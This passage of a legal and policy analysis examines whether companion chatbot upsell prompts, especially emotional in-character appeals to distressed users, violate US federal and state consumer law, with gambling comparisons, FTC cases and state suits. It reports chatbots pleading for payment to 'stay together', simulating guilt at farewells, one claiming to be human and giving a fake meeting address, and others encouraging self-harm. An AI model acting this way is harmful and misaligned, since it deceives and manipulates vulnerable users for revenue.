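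Some governments therefore impose limits that players cannot pay to avoid. According to Forrest and McHale, Finland's state gambling monopoly capped losses on online slots at €2,000 a month in 2022. Germany introduced a monthly deposit limit of €1,000 that applies across licensed operators, so customers can't avoid it by opening another account. A binding limit can still push people to unlicensed sites. Similarly, someone who reaches a compulsory limit on one companion app could download another, although an attached user might find switching harder than a gambler would because she would have to leave her companion behind.

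### How far the comparison holds

Chatbots resemble online gambling in ways that matter for monetization prompts. Both are available all night, have no natural end, and produce detailed records of how people behave. A betting company has to infer from a series of rapid deposits that something is wrong, whereas chatbot users often say so.

The behavioral markers would also transfer reasonably well to chatbots. Auer and Griffiths found that measures of behavior, including how often people made deposits, predicted gambling problems without data on the amounts of money involved. Adding the amounts made the fit worse, which should not happen when both models are fitted to the same data. But if behavior does predict problems without those amounts, the finding would be useful for chatbots, where a flat subscription makes spending a poor guide to compulsive use. A company could look for repeated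 purchases of extra messages in one night, or for accounts repeatedly deleted and restored.

Spending on chatbots is also concentrated, but that doesn't mean individual users spend a lot. If one user in seventy subscribed to Character.AI, then less than 2 percent of users provided all its subscription revenue. That is more concentrated than British online gambling, yet each subscriber paid about $10 a month. Concentrated revenue is more worrying when there is no limit on how much the heaviest customers can spend.

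For many chatbots, the most important difference from gambling is pricing. A gambler who stays up all night can lose more with every bet, while a chatbot subscriber who talks all night pays nothing extra and costs the company more in computing. The company still wants her to renew, but it has less financial reason to keep her talking that night. This does not apply to message packs, in-app currency or random draws. Someone buying Replika's 100-message packs pays more the longer she talks, and Linky's card draws add the uncertain rewards that gambling depends on.

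Gamblers often chase their losses, betting more to win back what they have lost. Chatbot users place no wager, so they have no equivalent financial loss to recover. They may still pay to repair a quarrel with a companion or preserve its memories, but researchers have not shown that this leads to the same pattern of escalating spending.

Chatbots may also offer benefits that change what rule would be fair. Gamblers pay for entertainment, but some chatbot users feel less lonely or find it easier to talk about their problems. A British gambling company must stop marketing to a customer who shows strong signs of harm, and the customer loses little by not receiving a free bet. If a chatbot company hid every way to subscribe from a distressed user, it might keep her from buying something helpful. It could instead stop promoting the subscription but leave it available in the settings. The in-character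 sales appeal would then disappear, and the plain limit notice could still include the reset time but not the offer.

Researchers also lack an agreed measure of harm from chatbot use, so a company would have trouble deciding which users its markers should identify. Long conversations could be a sign of compulsive use, a bereavement or an interesting project. Gambling researchers have not fully solved this problem either. According to *A scoping review of routinely collected linked data*, the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI) was not designed to measure harm, although seven of its nine questions concern the consequences of gambling. *Online Gambling Detection Systems*, another review, notes that studies of detection software check their predictions against substitutes for a clinical diagnosis. But with the PGSI, different researchers can at least try to predict the same score. A chatbot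 company could start by asking a sample of users whether they had tried to cut down, lost sleep or regretted a purchase, then test which account behaviors were associated with their answers.

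## When does such a prompt break US federal consumer law?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies on two general laws, because no federal statute deals specifically with sales prompts in chatbots. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive and unfair practices, and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) regulates online subscriptions that renew until the customer cancels. Companies are most at risk under these laws when they mislead people about what they are buying or charge them without permission. Federal law has no equivalent of the British ban on marketing to gamblers who show strong signs of harm, and it is much less clear whether a company may make an honest offer to someone who is visibly distressed.

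### Deception

A company's practice counts as deceptive when it would probably mislead a reasonable customer in that situation about something material, meaning something likely to affect what she does or buys. The FTC (2016) restated this test in a policy on advertisements that look like something else. The agency does not have to prove that anyone meant to mislead, so a company could not defend a misleading sales line just by showing that its model produced it without instructions.

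The plain limit notice passes this test as long as it is accurate. It would be deceptive if the free messages actually came back at noon, or if the company did not mention that subscribers also had a low message limit.

The in-character sales appeal is riskier for the company, perhaps because of what it implies about when the service will be available rather than because of its most emotional words. "Please subscribe so we can stay together" implies that the user and the character cannot stay together otherwise, but the user's free messages return at six in the morning. A court could check this claim against the app's settings without considering whether software can have feelings. The company might answer that the user had used the free plan before and knew the quota renewed every day. The FTC would have a better case against an app that made the appeal to new users and never showed them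 the reset time.

"I don't want to lose you" is harder to classify. The FTC expects companies to have evidence for factual claims, and no company has evidence that its companion chatbot fears separation. But a company could argue that users don't take the line as a factual claim because they know they are talking to software. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a company is not responsible for every odd reading of its words. Its example is a bakery, which may sell "Danish pastry" even if a few customers think it comes from Denmark.

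More people treat a companion chatbot as a real partner than believe all Danish pastry is made in Denmark, the FTC's example of a misunderstanding too rare to make a claim deceptive. When a company targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message. For an app marketed to lonely people, that could mean a reasonable lonely person. It is less clear that the test would account for a user's breakup that same evening, unless the company's software had picked out users who seemed upset.

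Materiality is probably easier to establish. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and a company that puts a line in a sales pitch presumably expects it to help sales. That expectation may be wrong, since people in De Freitas's experiments were more inclined to quit the app when the bot claimed to need them.

Even if the plea did sell more subscriptions, that would not prove deception, because the plea can move people who do not believe it. A user who knows that the character is a program might still pay because its words make her feel guilty. In that case, the company has pressured her without misleading her.

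The FTC has a more established theory for messages that conceal that they are selling something. The agency has treated it as deceptive for a sales representative to misrepresent why he first contacted a customer. A notification in which a character says it has been worrying about the user would be similar if it opened a subscription screen. The test appeal is less similar because it openly asks for a subscription and gives the price.

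### Unfairness

A truthful prompt can still be unfair. The FTC (1980) explained the modern test in a letter to two senators, and Congress wrote it into the FTC Act in 1994. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

These limits followed a period when the FTC used the power more freely, including to try to restrict television advertising to children. J. Howard Beales, a former director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, describes the history as the "rise, fall, and resurrection of unfairness". In the 1980 letter, the FTC also stopped treating unethical conduct as a separate ground for action, so cruelty alone would not make it unlawful to interrupt a woman with a monetization prompt on the night her partner leaves her.

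#### Substantial injury

Most substantial injuries are financial. A single charge of $9.99 is small, but the FTC can add together the small harms done to many people. Suppose an app randomly shows distressed users either the plain notice or the in-character appeal, and the appeal produces 20,000 more subscriptions. Those extra subscriptions would cost users $199,800 in the first month.

The FTC would find it harder to show that this money is an injury, because the buyers agreed to pay and received the messages they paid for, and some will be glad they did. Injury is much easier to show when a company charges people who never agreed or did not know that a payment would recur. Surveys showing that many buyers regretted subscribing would help the FTC, but people also regret many purchases that nobody considers unfair.

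Distress is also an uncertain basis for a case. The FTC wrote in 1980 that emotional impact would not ordinarily make a practice unfair. A footnote allows an exception for extreme cases that also involve clear, tangible injury, and compares them to the federal law against harassing late-night calls by debt collectors. Health risks can also make a practice unfair. If sales prompts worsened suicidal users' crises, the agency would have a stronger claim than one about a $9.99 charge, but it would need evidence of that harm.

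#### Reasonable avoidance

The user in the example can close the app, wait until morning or cancel the subscription later. But the FTC says it may act when a seller "takes advantage of an obstacle to the free exercise of consumer decisionmaking". The seller need not have created the obstacle, so it would not matter that the company did not cause her breakup.

In one example from the 1980 letter, a company dismantled people's home furnaces and refused to reassemble them until the owners bought parts or services. In another, the Arthur Murray dance studio used teams of salesmen who put emotional pressure on customers and wouldn't let them leave the room until they signed a contract. The FTC also mentions "undue influence over highly susceptible classes of purchasers", such as selling fraudulent cures to seriously ill cancer patients.

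That last phrase could describe a companion app that sells to people in despair, but the cancer case, against Travel King, mainly involved deception. The patients' vulnerability was one reason the FTC banned the advertisements entirely instead of requiring clearer disclosures. It added that undue influence in advertising is difficult to define, and that it would act only against "substantial coercive-like practices and significant consumer injury".

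The FTC can sometimes call a practice unfair even if it involves no deception or coercion. The D.C. Circuit (1985) upheld the agency's ban on certain terms in consumer loans, including some that let lenders take a borrower's wages without going to court. Opponents had argued that the FTC could act only against deceit, coercion or concealment. Lenders put these terms in their standard contracts, so borrowers had little chance of finding a loan without them.

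A chatbot user can leave more easily than the dance studio's customers could and has more alternatives than those borrowers had. But someone who has confided in the same companion for two years cannot get that companion from a competitor. A court might therefore treat long attachment, but not a single evening's distress, as an obstacle to free choice. The FTC's argument would be stronger if the app had helped cause the distress, for instance by starting a quarrel just before the user's free messages ran out.

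#### Benefits

Subscriptions pay for a service that many people use for free, and continuing the conversation may help a distressed user. The FTC must weigh these benefits, along with the cost of any remedy. The benefits strongly support the plain limit notice. The in-character appeal is harder to justify on these grounds because the plain notice offers the same subscription at the same price. The emotional wording adds little benefit unless users enjoy having the character ask.

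### Subscriptions and ROSCA

A negative option is an arrangement in which a seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to pay, as Rijo (2026), in *Explaining negative option billing*, describes. A subscription that renews automatically is the usual example. Under ROSCA, which Congress passed in 2010, an online seller must:

- clearly disclose all material terms before it obtains the customer's billing information
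- get the customer's express informed consent before charging her
- provide a simple way to stop the recurring charges

The plain limit notice is a good start because it states the price, the billing period and that the subscription renews. The company must also get clear consent and provide easy cancellation, and the notice alone does not show whether it does either. The in-character appeal leaves out the renewal, though a user might infer it from "$9.99 a month". A clear purchase screen could supply the missing terms before the user entered her card details.

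ROSCA does not address the emotional state in which someone consents. A grieving user who understands the terms and presses the button has probably given the informed consent it requires. Section 5 still applies to one-time purchases such as Replika's packs of 100 messages, but ROSCA does not, even though such purchases may appeal more to someone who cannot stop.

A character's reaction to cancellation could raise a ROSCA problem if users had to cancel by chatting with the character and it kept arguing, because the process would no longer be simple. A plea like the one from Nomi's character does not by itself prevent anyone from cancelling.

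The FTC has a practical reason to prefer ROSCA cases. It can seek civil penalties for ROSCA violations but generally not for a company's first violation of Section 5, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder to obtain refunds under Section 5 alone. Suits over subscription terms can therefore bring in more money than suits over emotional pressure, and they are also easier to prove.

### The click-to-cancel rule

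In October 2024, the FTC tried to strengthen these protections with its "click-to-cancel" rule, which would have required companies to make cancelling as easy as signing up. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the rule down on July 8, 2025, shortly before its main provisions were due to take effect. According to McDermott's *FTC seeks public input on revamp of Negative Option Rule*, the court found that the agency had skipped a required preliminary analysis of the rule's effects. The court did not decide that requiring easy cancellation was unreasonable.

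The ruling restored the 1973 version of the rule, which covers only prenotification plans, as Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding* explains. In such a plan, a seller such as a book club tells members what it will send next and charges them unless they decline. The restored rule does not cover an ordinary chatbot subscription.

On March 11, 2026, the FTC restarted its negative option rulemaking with an advance notice, an early step that asks for comments. Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026) reports that the notice contains no draft rule and that the FTC is asking whether a new rule is needed. To adopt one, the agency would still have to publish a proposal and take further comments.

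The notice's questions about "saves" could matter for companion apps. Saves are attempts to persuade a customer who is cancelling to stay, usually with a discount. The FTC asked for data on how many people accept them, how much money those people save and whether saves make cancelling harder, according to Cooley's *FTC Issues New Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Negative Option Marketing* (2026). A chatbot character's plea to stay is also an attempt to keep the customer, but it saves her no money. The 2024 rule might not have stopped such pleas, because the FTC had dropped a proposed restriction on saves from the final text.

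Comments closed on April 13, 2026. ROSCA remains in force in the meantime, and Advertising Law Updates' *Free Trial. Auto Renewal. Federal Lawsuit* reports that the FTC has continued to bring cases under it.

### What FTC staff said about attachment

The FTC's most direct advice on companion apps came in *Succor Borne Every Minute*, a June 2024 post on its business blog by Michael Atleson, an attorney in its advertising division. Atleson told companies not to manipulate people through their attachments to bots, "such as by inducing people to pay for more services". He also wrote that a bot should not plead with someone who is trying to cancel. He had already warned in *The Luring Test* about the commercial use of generative AI to change people's behavior.

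The in-character sales appeal does almost exactly what the 2024 post advises against. The plain limit notice does not, even if the user is very attached, because it does not use the relationship to persuade her.

The post is staff advice, which does not bind the commissioners, the courts or companies. It shows how one part of the agency understood Section 5 at the time, and the agency's priorities have since changed. Andrew Ferguson, the current chairman, told MLex (2026) that he would apply existing law on deception, unfairness and false advertising to chatbots without creating new doctrines for AI. In December 2025, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that people had used to generate fake reviews, saying that the original complaint unduly burdened innovation.

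Section 5 has not changed, so a future Commission could still adopt Atleson's reasoning. It would have to prove deception or unfairness in court, and the blog post would not make that easier.

### The inquiry into companion chatbots

The FTC's September 2025 inquiry could provide some of the missing evidence. The FTC sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies (which owns Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It did not send one to Luka, the maker of Replika, despite the advocacy groups' petition eight months earlier. It also did not send orders to the companies behind the other four apps that Rauh and colleagues examined.

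The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* goes into detail about money. Each company had to describe every way it makes or plans to make money from its companion products, including subscriptions, advertisements, in-app purchases and the sale of user data. It also had to disclose:

- any connection it had drawn between revenue and how much people use the product, with the related research
- monthly revenue from each source, divided by users' age
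- plans and features meant to make chat sessions longer or more frequent
- monthly subscriber numbers, and the time spent by typical users and the heaviest 5 percent

In its order, the FTC defined research to include A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of something to different users and compares the results. If a company had tested emotional sales messages and linked the results to engagement, it should have had to hand over those results. The FTC also asked how companies categorize users' behavior and what they know about harm from excessive use.

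None of the questions directly covers how often users see an offer while distressed, or whether a conversation's emotional content affects when offers appear. Revenue by age group would not show either. A company that has the relevant records might be able to complete most of the order without analyzing them.

The inquiry is mainly about children and teenagers. In a separate statement, Commissioner Mark Meador cited reports of teenage suicides and of Meta guidance allowing its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. In *Letter to FTC re AI Chatbots* (February 2026), Senators Scott and Gillibrand urged the agency to consider vulnerable older adults too. They described a man who had trouble concentrating after a stroke. His AI companion assured him that it was a real person and gave him a fake address where they could meet.

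The inquiry has not yet produced a report. Ferguson told MLex in June 2026 that companies were cooperating and that he expected to publish one "sometime next year". He said such studies usually take about five years and that the FTC had limited the number of companies to finish sooner. He wanted to understand the market before bringing enforcement cases. The report can use companies' confidential information only in aggregated or anonymous form, so it may not reveal how any particular app sells subscriptions.

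The FTC opened another AI investigation in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). It later subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Those subjects are not closely related to upgrade offers.

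### The closest cases

With no federal decision on a companion app's sales prompts, earlier cases about subscriptions, games and social apps are the best guide.

| Case | Conduct the FTC challenged | Legal basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Prime | Enrolling people without clear consent and making cancellation difficult | Section 5 and ROSCA | $2.5 billion settlement in September 2025 |
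| Epic Games | Button layouts that caused unwanted purchases; locking the accounts of players who disputed charges | Section 5, unfairness | $245 million settlement in December 2022 |
| Match Group | Advertising messages from suspected scammers; a misleading guarantee; difficult cancellation | Section 5 and ROSCA | Court dismissed the claims about scammers' messages in 2022; $14 million settlement of the rest in August 2025 |
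| Sendit | Inventing messages to sell subscriptions; hiding weekly charges; collecting children's data | Section 5, ROSCA and the children's privacy law COPPA | Complaint filed in September 2025 |
| Genesis Tech (PDF Guru, Nebula and others) | Hiding renewals; charging without permission; obstructing cancellation | Section 5 and ROSCA | Court orders stopping the alleged practices while the case continues, from June 2026 |

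#### Messages that sell subscriptions

Match and Sendit are the closest cases to a bot that uses affection to sell. On Match.com, people without a subscription could learn that someone was interested in them but had to pay to read that person's message. The FTC alleged that Match advertised messages from accounts it already suspected were run by scammers. The agency counted almost 500,000 subscriptions bought within a day of such an advertisement between June 2016 and May 2018.

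A federal court in Texas rejected those claims because Section 230, a law that protects online services from liability for what other people post, covered the scammers' messages. This defense would probably be harder for a chatbot company to use, since its own model writes the character's messages.

Sendit, an app popular with teenagers, lets people send each other anonymous messages. According to Orrick's *DOJ files complaint against social media company* (2025), the government alleges that the company fabricated provocative messages and made users think their contacts had sent them. The company then allegedly sold subscriptions that promised to reveal the senders, without clearly disclosing the weekly charge of $8.99 or $9.99.

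Companion users normally know that a character is artificial, so a message from a Replika bot is not deceptive in the same way. Linky is closer to Sendit because its notifications did not make clear whether a person or an AI character had written them. If users subscribed because they believed a person was waiting for a reply, the FTC could argue that the company had misled them about who was writing, without having to show that the messages were emotionally manipulative.

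#### Consent and hidden terms

Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, arranged its buttons so that players could buy an item with a single press while trying to preview it or wake the game from sleep mode. Many of the purchases used the game's own currency. The FTC's case against Epic shows that the agency can treat small, in-game charges as a substantial injury when there are enough of them. But the case relied on players not having agreed to the purchases. A user who deliberately buys more time with a companion chatbot has agreed, even if she would have decided differently the next morning.

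In the Amazon case, the FTC complained about a cancellation process of four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, which employees had named after Homer's *Iliad*. Just before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had violated ROSCA by taking people's billing details before disclosing the terms of Prime. Whatever tone its character used, a companion app that asked for a card before explaining the renewal would have the same problem.

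The settlement also required Amazon to stop using a button labeled "No, I don't want Free Shipping" and give customers a clear way to decline. The label put a little emotional pressure on people who wanted to say no. But the settlement did not establish that such pressure is illegal, because the case concerned whether customers understood that they were joining Prime.

The FTC's 2026 case against Genesis Tech covers a wider range of products, including PDF Guru, a document editor, and Nebula, which sells horoscopes and conversations with psychics. The FTC says that Nebula and four other products or product groups earned nearly $250 million between early 2023 and mid-2025. PYMNTS's *FTC Widens Subscription Crackdown* reports allegations that Nebula advertised a personal reading for $5 while its fine print disclosed a charge of $45 every 30 days. The companies also allegedly made extra offers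 look like confirmation steps, then charged customers' stored payment details.

The law firm Davis+Gilbert warns that clear terms on the payment page may not be enough if earlier messages suggested a single small payment. A chatbot could easily give that impression over several replies. If a character told a user that $5 would let them talk all night, and the payment screen then signed her up for $45 a month, the FTC could consider the whole conversation as well as that screen.

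The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California first issued an *Ex Parte Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), which also froze assets. Its later *Preliminary Injunction* applies to several of the defendants, including Spiritual Nebula Ltd. and the two founders. Neither order is a final decision that the companies broke the law.

### A truthful offer at a vulnerable moment

These cases cover hidden terms, false messages, unauthorized charges and obstructed cancellation. None was based on a truthful offer made to someone at a vulnerable moment. In announcing the case, the FTC described the same tactics for Nebula as for PDF Guru, although people may well consult a psychic through Nebula when they are grieving or worried about a relationship, and few people are distressed when they edit a PDF.

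The FTC could cite two older cases about pressure and vulnerability to show that a buyer's susceptibility matters. Arthur Murray's salesmen kept customers in a room, and Travel King misled seriously ill people about a cure. But the FTC would be asking a court to go further than these cases if the only pressure came from words on a screen that the user could close.

The plain limit notice is therefore probably legal under current federal law, as long as the payment and cancellation screens are honest. The in-character sales appeal is open to challenge, mainly because it implies that an overnight pause could end the relationship. Adding "or we can talk again for free at six" would remove that argument but not the emotional pressure. The FTC would then have to rely on unfairness and show that the pressure caused a substantial injury that users could not reasonably avoid.

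Such a case is unlikely soon because Ferguson prefers established theories. Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so the user herself would have to sue under state law.

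## What have US states done about it?

Every US state has its own law against unfair or deceptive business practices. The state's attorney general enforces it, and in most states customers can sue too. Since 2025, several states have also passed laws specifically for chatbots. Washington's prohibits something very close to the in-character sales appeal, but only when the user is a minor. Lawsuits over chatbots have so far mainly concerned safety, children and data, and sales prompts have been a minor part of them.

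### Kentucky's suit against Character.AI

Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas Adiwarsana, on January 8, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls it the first state action against an AI chatbot. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company marketed Character.AI as safe for children while its chatbots drew children into sexual conversations and encouraged self-harm and suicide. Two of the five counts rest on Kentucky's Consumer Protection Act, two on privacy and data laws, and one on unjust enrichment, a claim that someone has kept money they should not have.

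Money comes up several times in the complaint, usually in support of another point.

| Allegation about money | Its role in the case |
|---|---|
| The company sells a $9.99 monthly plan that gives characters better memory and lets users skip waiting rooms when the service is busy | Describes the product and helps show that the company does business in Kentucky |
| Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who later died by suicide, paid for this plan | Background, taken from his mother's lawsuit |
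| The company used children's chats, including emotional disclosures, to improve its model and generate subscription revenue | Supports the claims about children's data |
| The company put growth and future profits ahead of safety and earned millions of dollars | Suggests a motive |
| The company kept "subscription fees obtained through deception" | Supports the demand that it give up its profits |

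The public text of the complaint does not allege anything about upsells or the timing or wording of offers. The waiting rooms resemble a usage limit, since a distressed user could encounter one at a busy hour and pay to skip it, but they appear only in a footnote. The complaint also does not describe what led Setzer to subscribe. Kentucky redacted parts of the original filing and released some of them in October. The newly public passages described in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) are about self-harm and starvation.

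The deception Kentucky alleges is mainly about safety. The money the state wants the company to give up would include payments from a parent who subscribed because she believed the app was suitable for her son. It might also include a payment that followed an emotional plea from a character, but Kentucky does not argue that such a plea is itself unlawful.

Kentucky's lawsuit calls the company's conduct "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous", a broader standard of unfairness than the FTC now uses. This standard could matter more for sales prompts than anything the state alleges about subscriptions. If Kentucky's courts accept it, the state could argue that using a woman's breakup to sell her a subscription is unscrupulous, and would depend less on proving a substantial injury. The court may never have to decide whether unscrupulous conduct is enough, because Kentucky also alleges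 harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid.

The penalties could far exceed what users paid. Kentucky is seeking $2,000 for each willful violation. If a court treated every in-character sales appeal as a separate willful violation, 1,000 appeals would cost the company $2 million in penalties. Those appeals would have brought in $9,990 in first-month revenue if every one had led to a sale.

A ruling in another Kentucky case makes claims about design more plausible. According to State AG Report's *TikTok Can't Scroll Past Kentucky's Lawsuit*, a state court refused to dismiss claims that TikTok used features such as infinite scrolling and push notifications to drive compulsive use among minors. Kentucky brought those claims under the same consumer protection act. They concern time spent on the app, and the court has not decided whether they are true. Still, a future complaint could describe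 a paywall that interrupts a quarrel with a companion chatbot as a similar design feature.

The Character.AI case is unresolved. In the materials it reviewed in early December, Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) found no court ruling on the allegations.

### The suits against OpenAI

Eight states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that each state filed in its own courts, but the states coordinated and have the same lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages. The suits followed an $18 billion settlement with Meta over children's safety, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026).

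The states mainly claim that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it was harmful. They cite conversations that allegedly encouraged suicide, violence and delusions, or gave dangerous medical advice. They also claim that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. Neither claim concerns how the company sells subscriptions. The financial harms that Bernard and Hendrix mention include those from the chatbot's bad tax advice.

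The states' allegation closest to monetization is that OpenAI manipulates users into spending more time with ChatGPT and depending on it. As evidence, they cite the chatbot's flattery and imitation of human emotion. To turn this into a claim about sales, they would have to show how the extra time produces revenue, which is difficult for subscribers who pay a flat fee. It would be easier for free users, who see advertisements during longer sessions or are offered an upgrade when they reach a limit on images or uploads.

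Florida sued OpenAI in June and, like Kentucky, treats money mainly as a motive. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* describes a ten-count complaint that accuses the company of putting revenue ahead of documented harms. The Florida Attorney General also estimates that OpenAI earns millions of dollars a year from users in the state, but uses the figure to show that Florida's courts have jurisdiction.

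OpenAI responded to the eight states by citing its parental controls, break reminders and protections for teenagers, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company also said it wanted industry-wide AI policies. The cases are at an early stage and may take years.

A separate investigation could produce better evidence about sales. In June, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of a coalition of states. According to a source cited in Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026), the subpoena demands documents on advertising and on how the company engages and retains users, including minors and older people. Those documents could include records of experiments on upgrade offers, if OpenAI has run any.

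### What the bankruptcy does to consumer claims

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy nine months after Kentucky sued it. A bankruptcy filing normally pauses lawsuits against a company, but federal law makes an exception for governments enforcing consumer protection and safety laws. So Kentucky can probably still seek an injunction and a penalty in state court, but it would have to collect any money from the company through the bankruptcy court, along with other creditors. The pause usually covers only those who have filed for bankruptcy, so the case against the two founders could continue too.

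Customers are in a weaker position. A subscriber who believed a character had misled her into paying $9.99 could not start or continue an ordinary lawsuit against the company without the bankruptcy court's permission. She would have to file a claim and wait with other unsecured creditors, who often receive only part of what they are owed. She would get back about $1 if they received ten cents on the dollar.

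The states' main concern in the bankruptcy has been what the buyer would do with the product and its data. On October 14, a coalition of 40 attorneys general filed a notice asking for safety and privacy protections in any sale. The notice reserved the states' right to object but was not itself a lawsuit or formal objection, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the coalition also warned that a buyer could reverse the restrictions Character.AI had voluntarily placed on minors.

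Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that by November, 41 states and the District of Columbia had joined in opposing the sale of user data. In early December, Character.AI announced that a bidder had won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The sale will include user data, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

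Adults' chats contain details of breakups, loneliness and mental health problems. A buyer could compare those chats with purchase records to learn when people are most likely to pay. Nothing suggests that the winning bidder plans to do this. But privacy terms in the sale could prevent it more directly than any of the lawsuits, because even before the buyer sends any offers, the terms could restrict how it uses the chats.

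### The new chatbot laws

California and New York passed the first broad laws on companion chatbots in 2025. Utah passed a narrower law on mental health chatbots that year, and Washington passed a law on companion chatbots in 2026. The table describes these laws as they were enacted.

| Law | Whom it protects | Clause on spending or advertising | Who enforces it, and the penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
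| California SB 243 | All users of companion chatbots, with extra duties for known minors | None | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | January 1, 2026 |
| New York's AI companion law | All users | None | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day | November 5, 2025 |
| Utah HB 452 | All users of mental health chatbots | Requires labels on advertisements in the chat and limits the use of conversations to target them | State consumer protection division; up to $2,500 per violation | May 7, 2025 |
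| Washington HB 2225 | All users of companion chatbots, with extra duties for minors | Bars requests for money framed as necessary to maintain the relationship, for minors only | Attorney general and injured consumers, under the state's Consumer Protection Act | January 1, 2027 |

California's law applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. If a reasonable person could mistake the bot for a human, the company must disclose that the bot is AI. The company must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, such as referring them to a crisis line. At least every three hours, it must remind users it knows are minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Before passing the bill, legislators removed a clause that would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop bots from giving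 rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. That clause might have covered some of the levels and random draws that companion apps sell.

New York requires a similar procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Companies must also tell every user, including adults, that they are not communicating with a human. They must do so at the start of a conversation (but need not do so more than once a day) and at least every three hours while it continues.

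Utah's law addresses advertising much more directly, but it covers only chatbots that a company presents as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or that a reasonable person would believe can do so. An ordinary companion app would probably fall outside it. A company that advertised mental health benefits for its app, as the advocacy groups accuse Replika's maker of doing, would find it harder to argue that the app was exempt.

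Washington has the most detailed list of prohibited tactics. When a company knows a user is a minor, or directs its chatbot at minors, it must take reasonable steps to prevent what the law calls manipulative engagement techniques. These include simulating loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave, which would cover many of the farewells De Freitas's team recorded. They also include asking for gifts, in-app purchases or other spending to keep the relationship going.

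Older subscription laws also apply. California's automatic renewal law, for example, lets a company make a retention offer to a customer who is cancelling online, but the company must also show a button that cancels immediately. A companion character could plead with the customer on that screen as long as the button stayed visible.

### How the two prompts fare

All four laws would allow a company to show the plain limit notice to an adult or a teenager. The notice does not imply that a human sent it, and it mentions a subscription without suggesting that the user needs one to keep her companion.

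The in-character sales appeal would almost certainly violate Washington's law if the company knew the user was 16. "Please subscribe so we can stay together" presents spending as the way to preserve the relationship, which is what the clause describes. The plea about not wanting to lose her would make the violation clearer. Private suits under Washington's Consumer Protection Act require an injury to business or property, so distress alone would not be enough, but a teenager who paid could show a financial loss.

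But the woman in the example is an adult, and Washington's spending clause depends on age. It does not cover the same words sent to her on the night her partner leaves, however attached or distressed she is. She would have to rely on general consumer protection law, where the best argument is that the appeal misleads her about what happens if she waits until morning.

Utah's law could help her if the app presented itself as a source of mental health support. The law lets a company use what a person writes to decide whether to advertise the chatbot itself, so it can time an upgrade offer for a bad night. However, the company may not use her messages to customize how it presents an advertisement, even one for its own chatbot. The words "not when you're hurting like this" seem to be customized in this way. The company might reply that a character's dialogue is not an advertisement, but the line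 includes a product name, a price and a request to buy.

Oddly, this distinction would let a mental health app in Utah detect a user's despair and respond with a standard upgrade banner, but probably not with a personalized plea. It restricts the wording of an offer but not its timing.

### Why reminders do little about sales

Telling users that a bot is not human protects people who might otherwise think it is. The woman in the example already knows her companion is software. She may subscribe because she misses the conversation or feels guilty about leaving, and another notice about AI doesn't address either reason. It also doesn't correct the false impression that subscribing is the only way to stay together. Salvi and colleagues found a similar problem when a chatbot promoted sponsored books: warnings and labels did not make it significantly less persuasive.

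Break reminders can come too late, after the sales prompt. A user with a free quota of 50 messages who sends one every two minutes will use them up in 100 minutes and see the sales prompt 80 minutes before a three-hour reminder is due. She would see the reminder first only if she waited more than about three and a half minutes between messages. If she subscribes and keeps talking, the reminder will arrive after the company has charged her.

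A reminder has little to do with how an app asks for money, though it could help someone who loses track of time and might lead some subscribers to stop for the night. A rule for sales prompts would have to govern the prompt itself, as Washington's does for minors.

### Free speech objections

Companies can argue that restrictions on what a chatbot writes violate the First Amendment. In the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death, Character Technologies argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to continue and declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case will not produce an appeals court ruling on the question.

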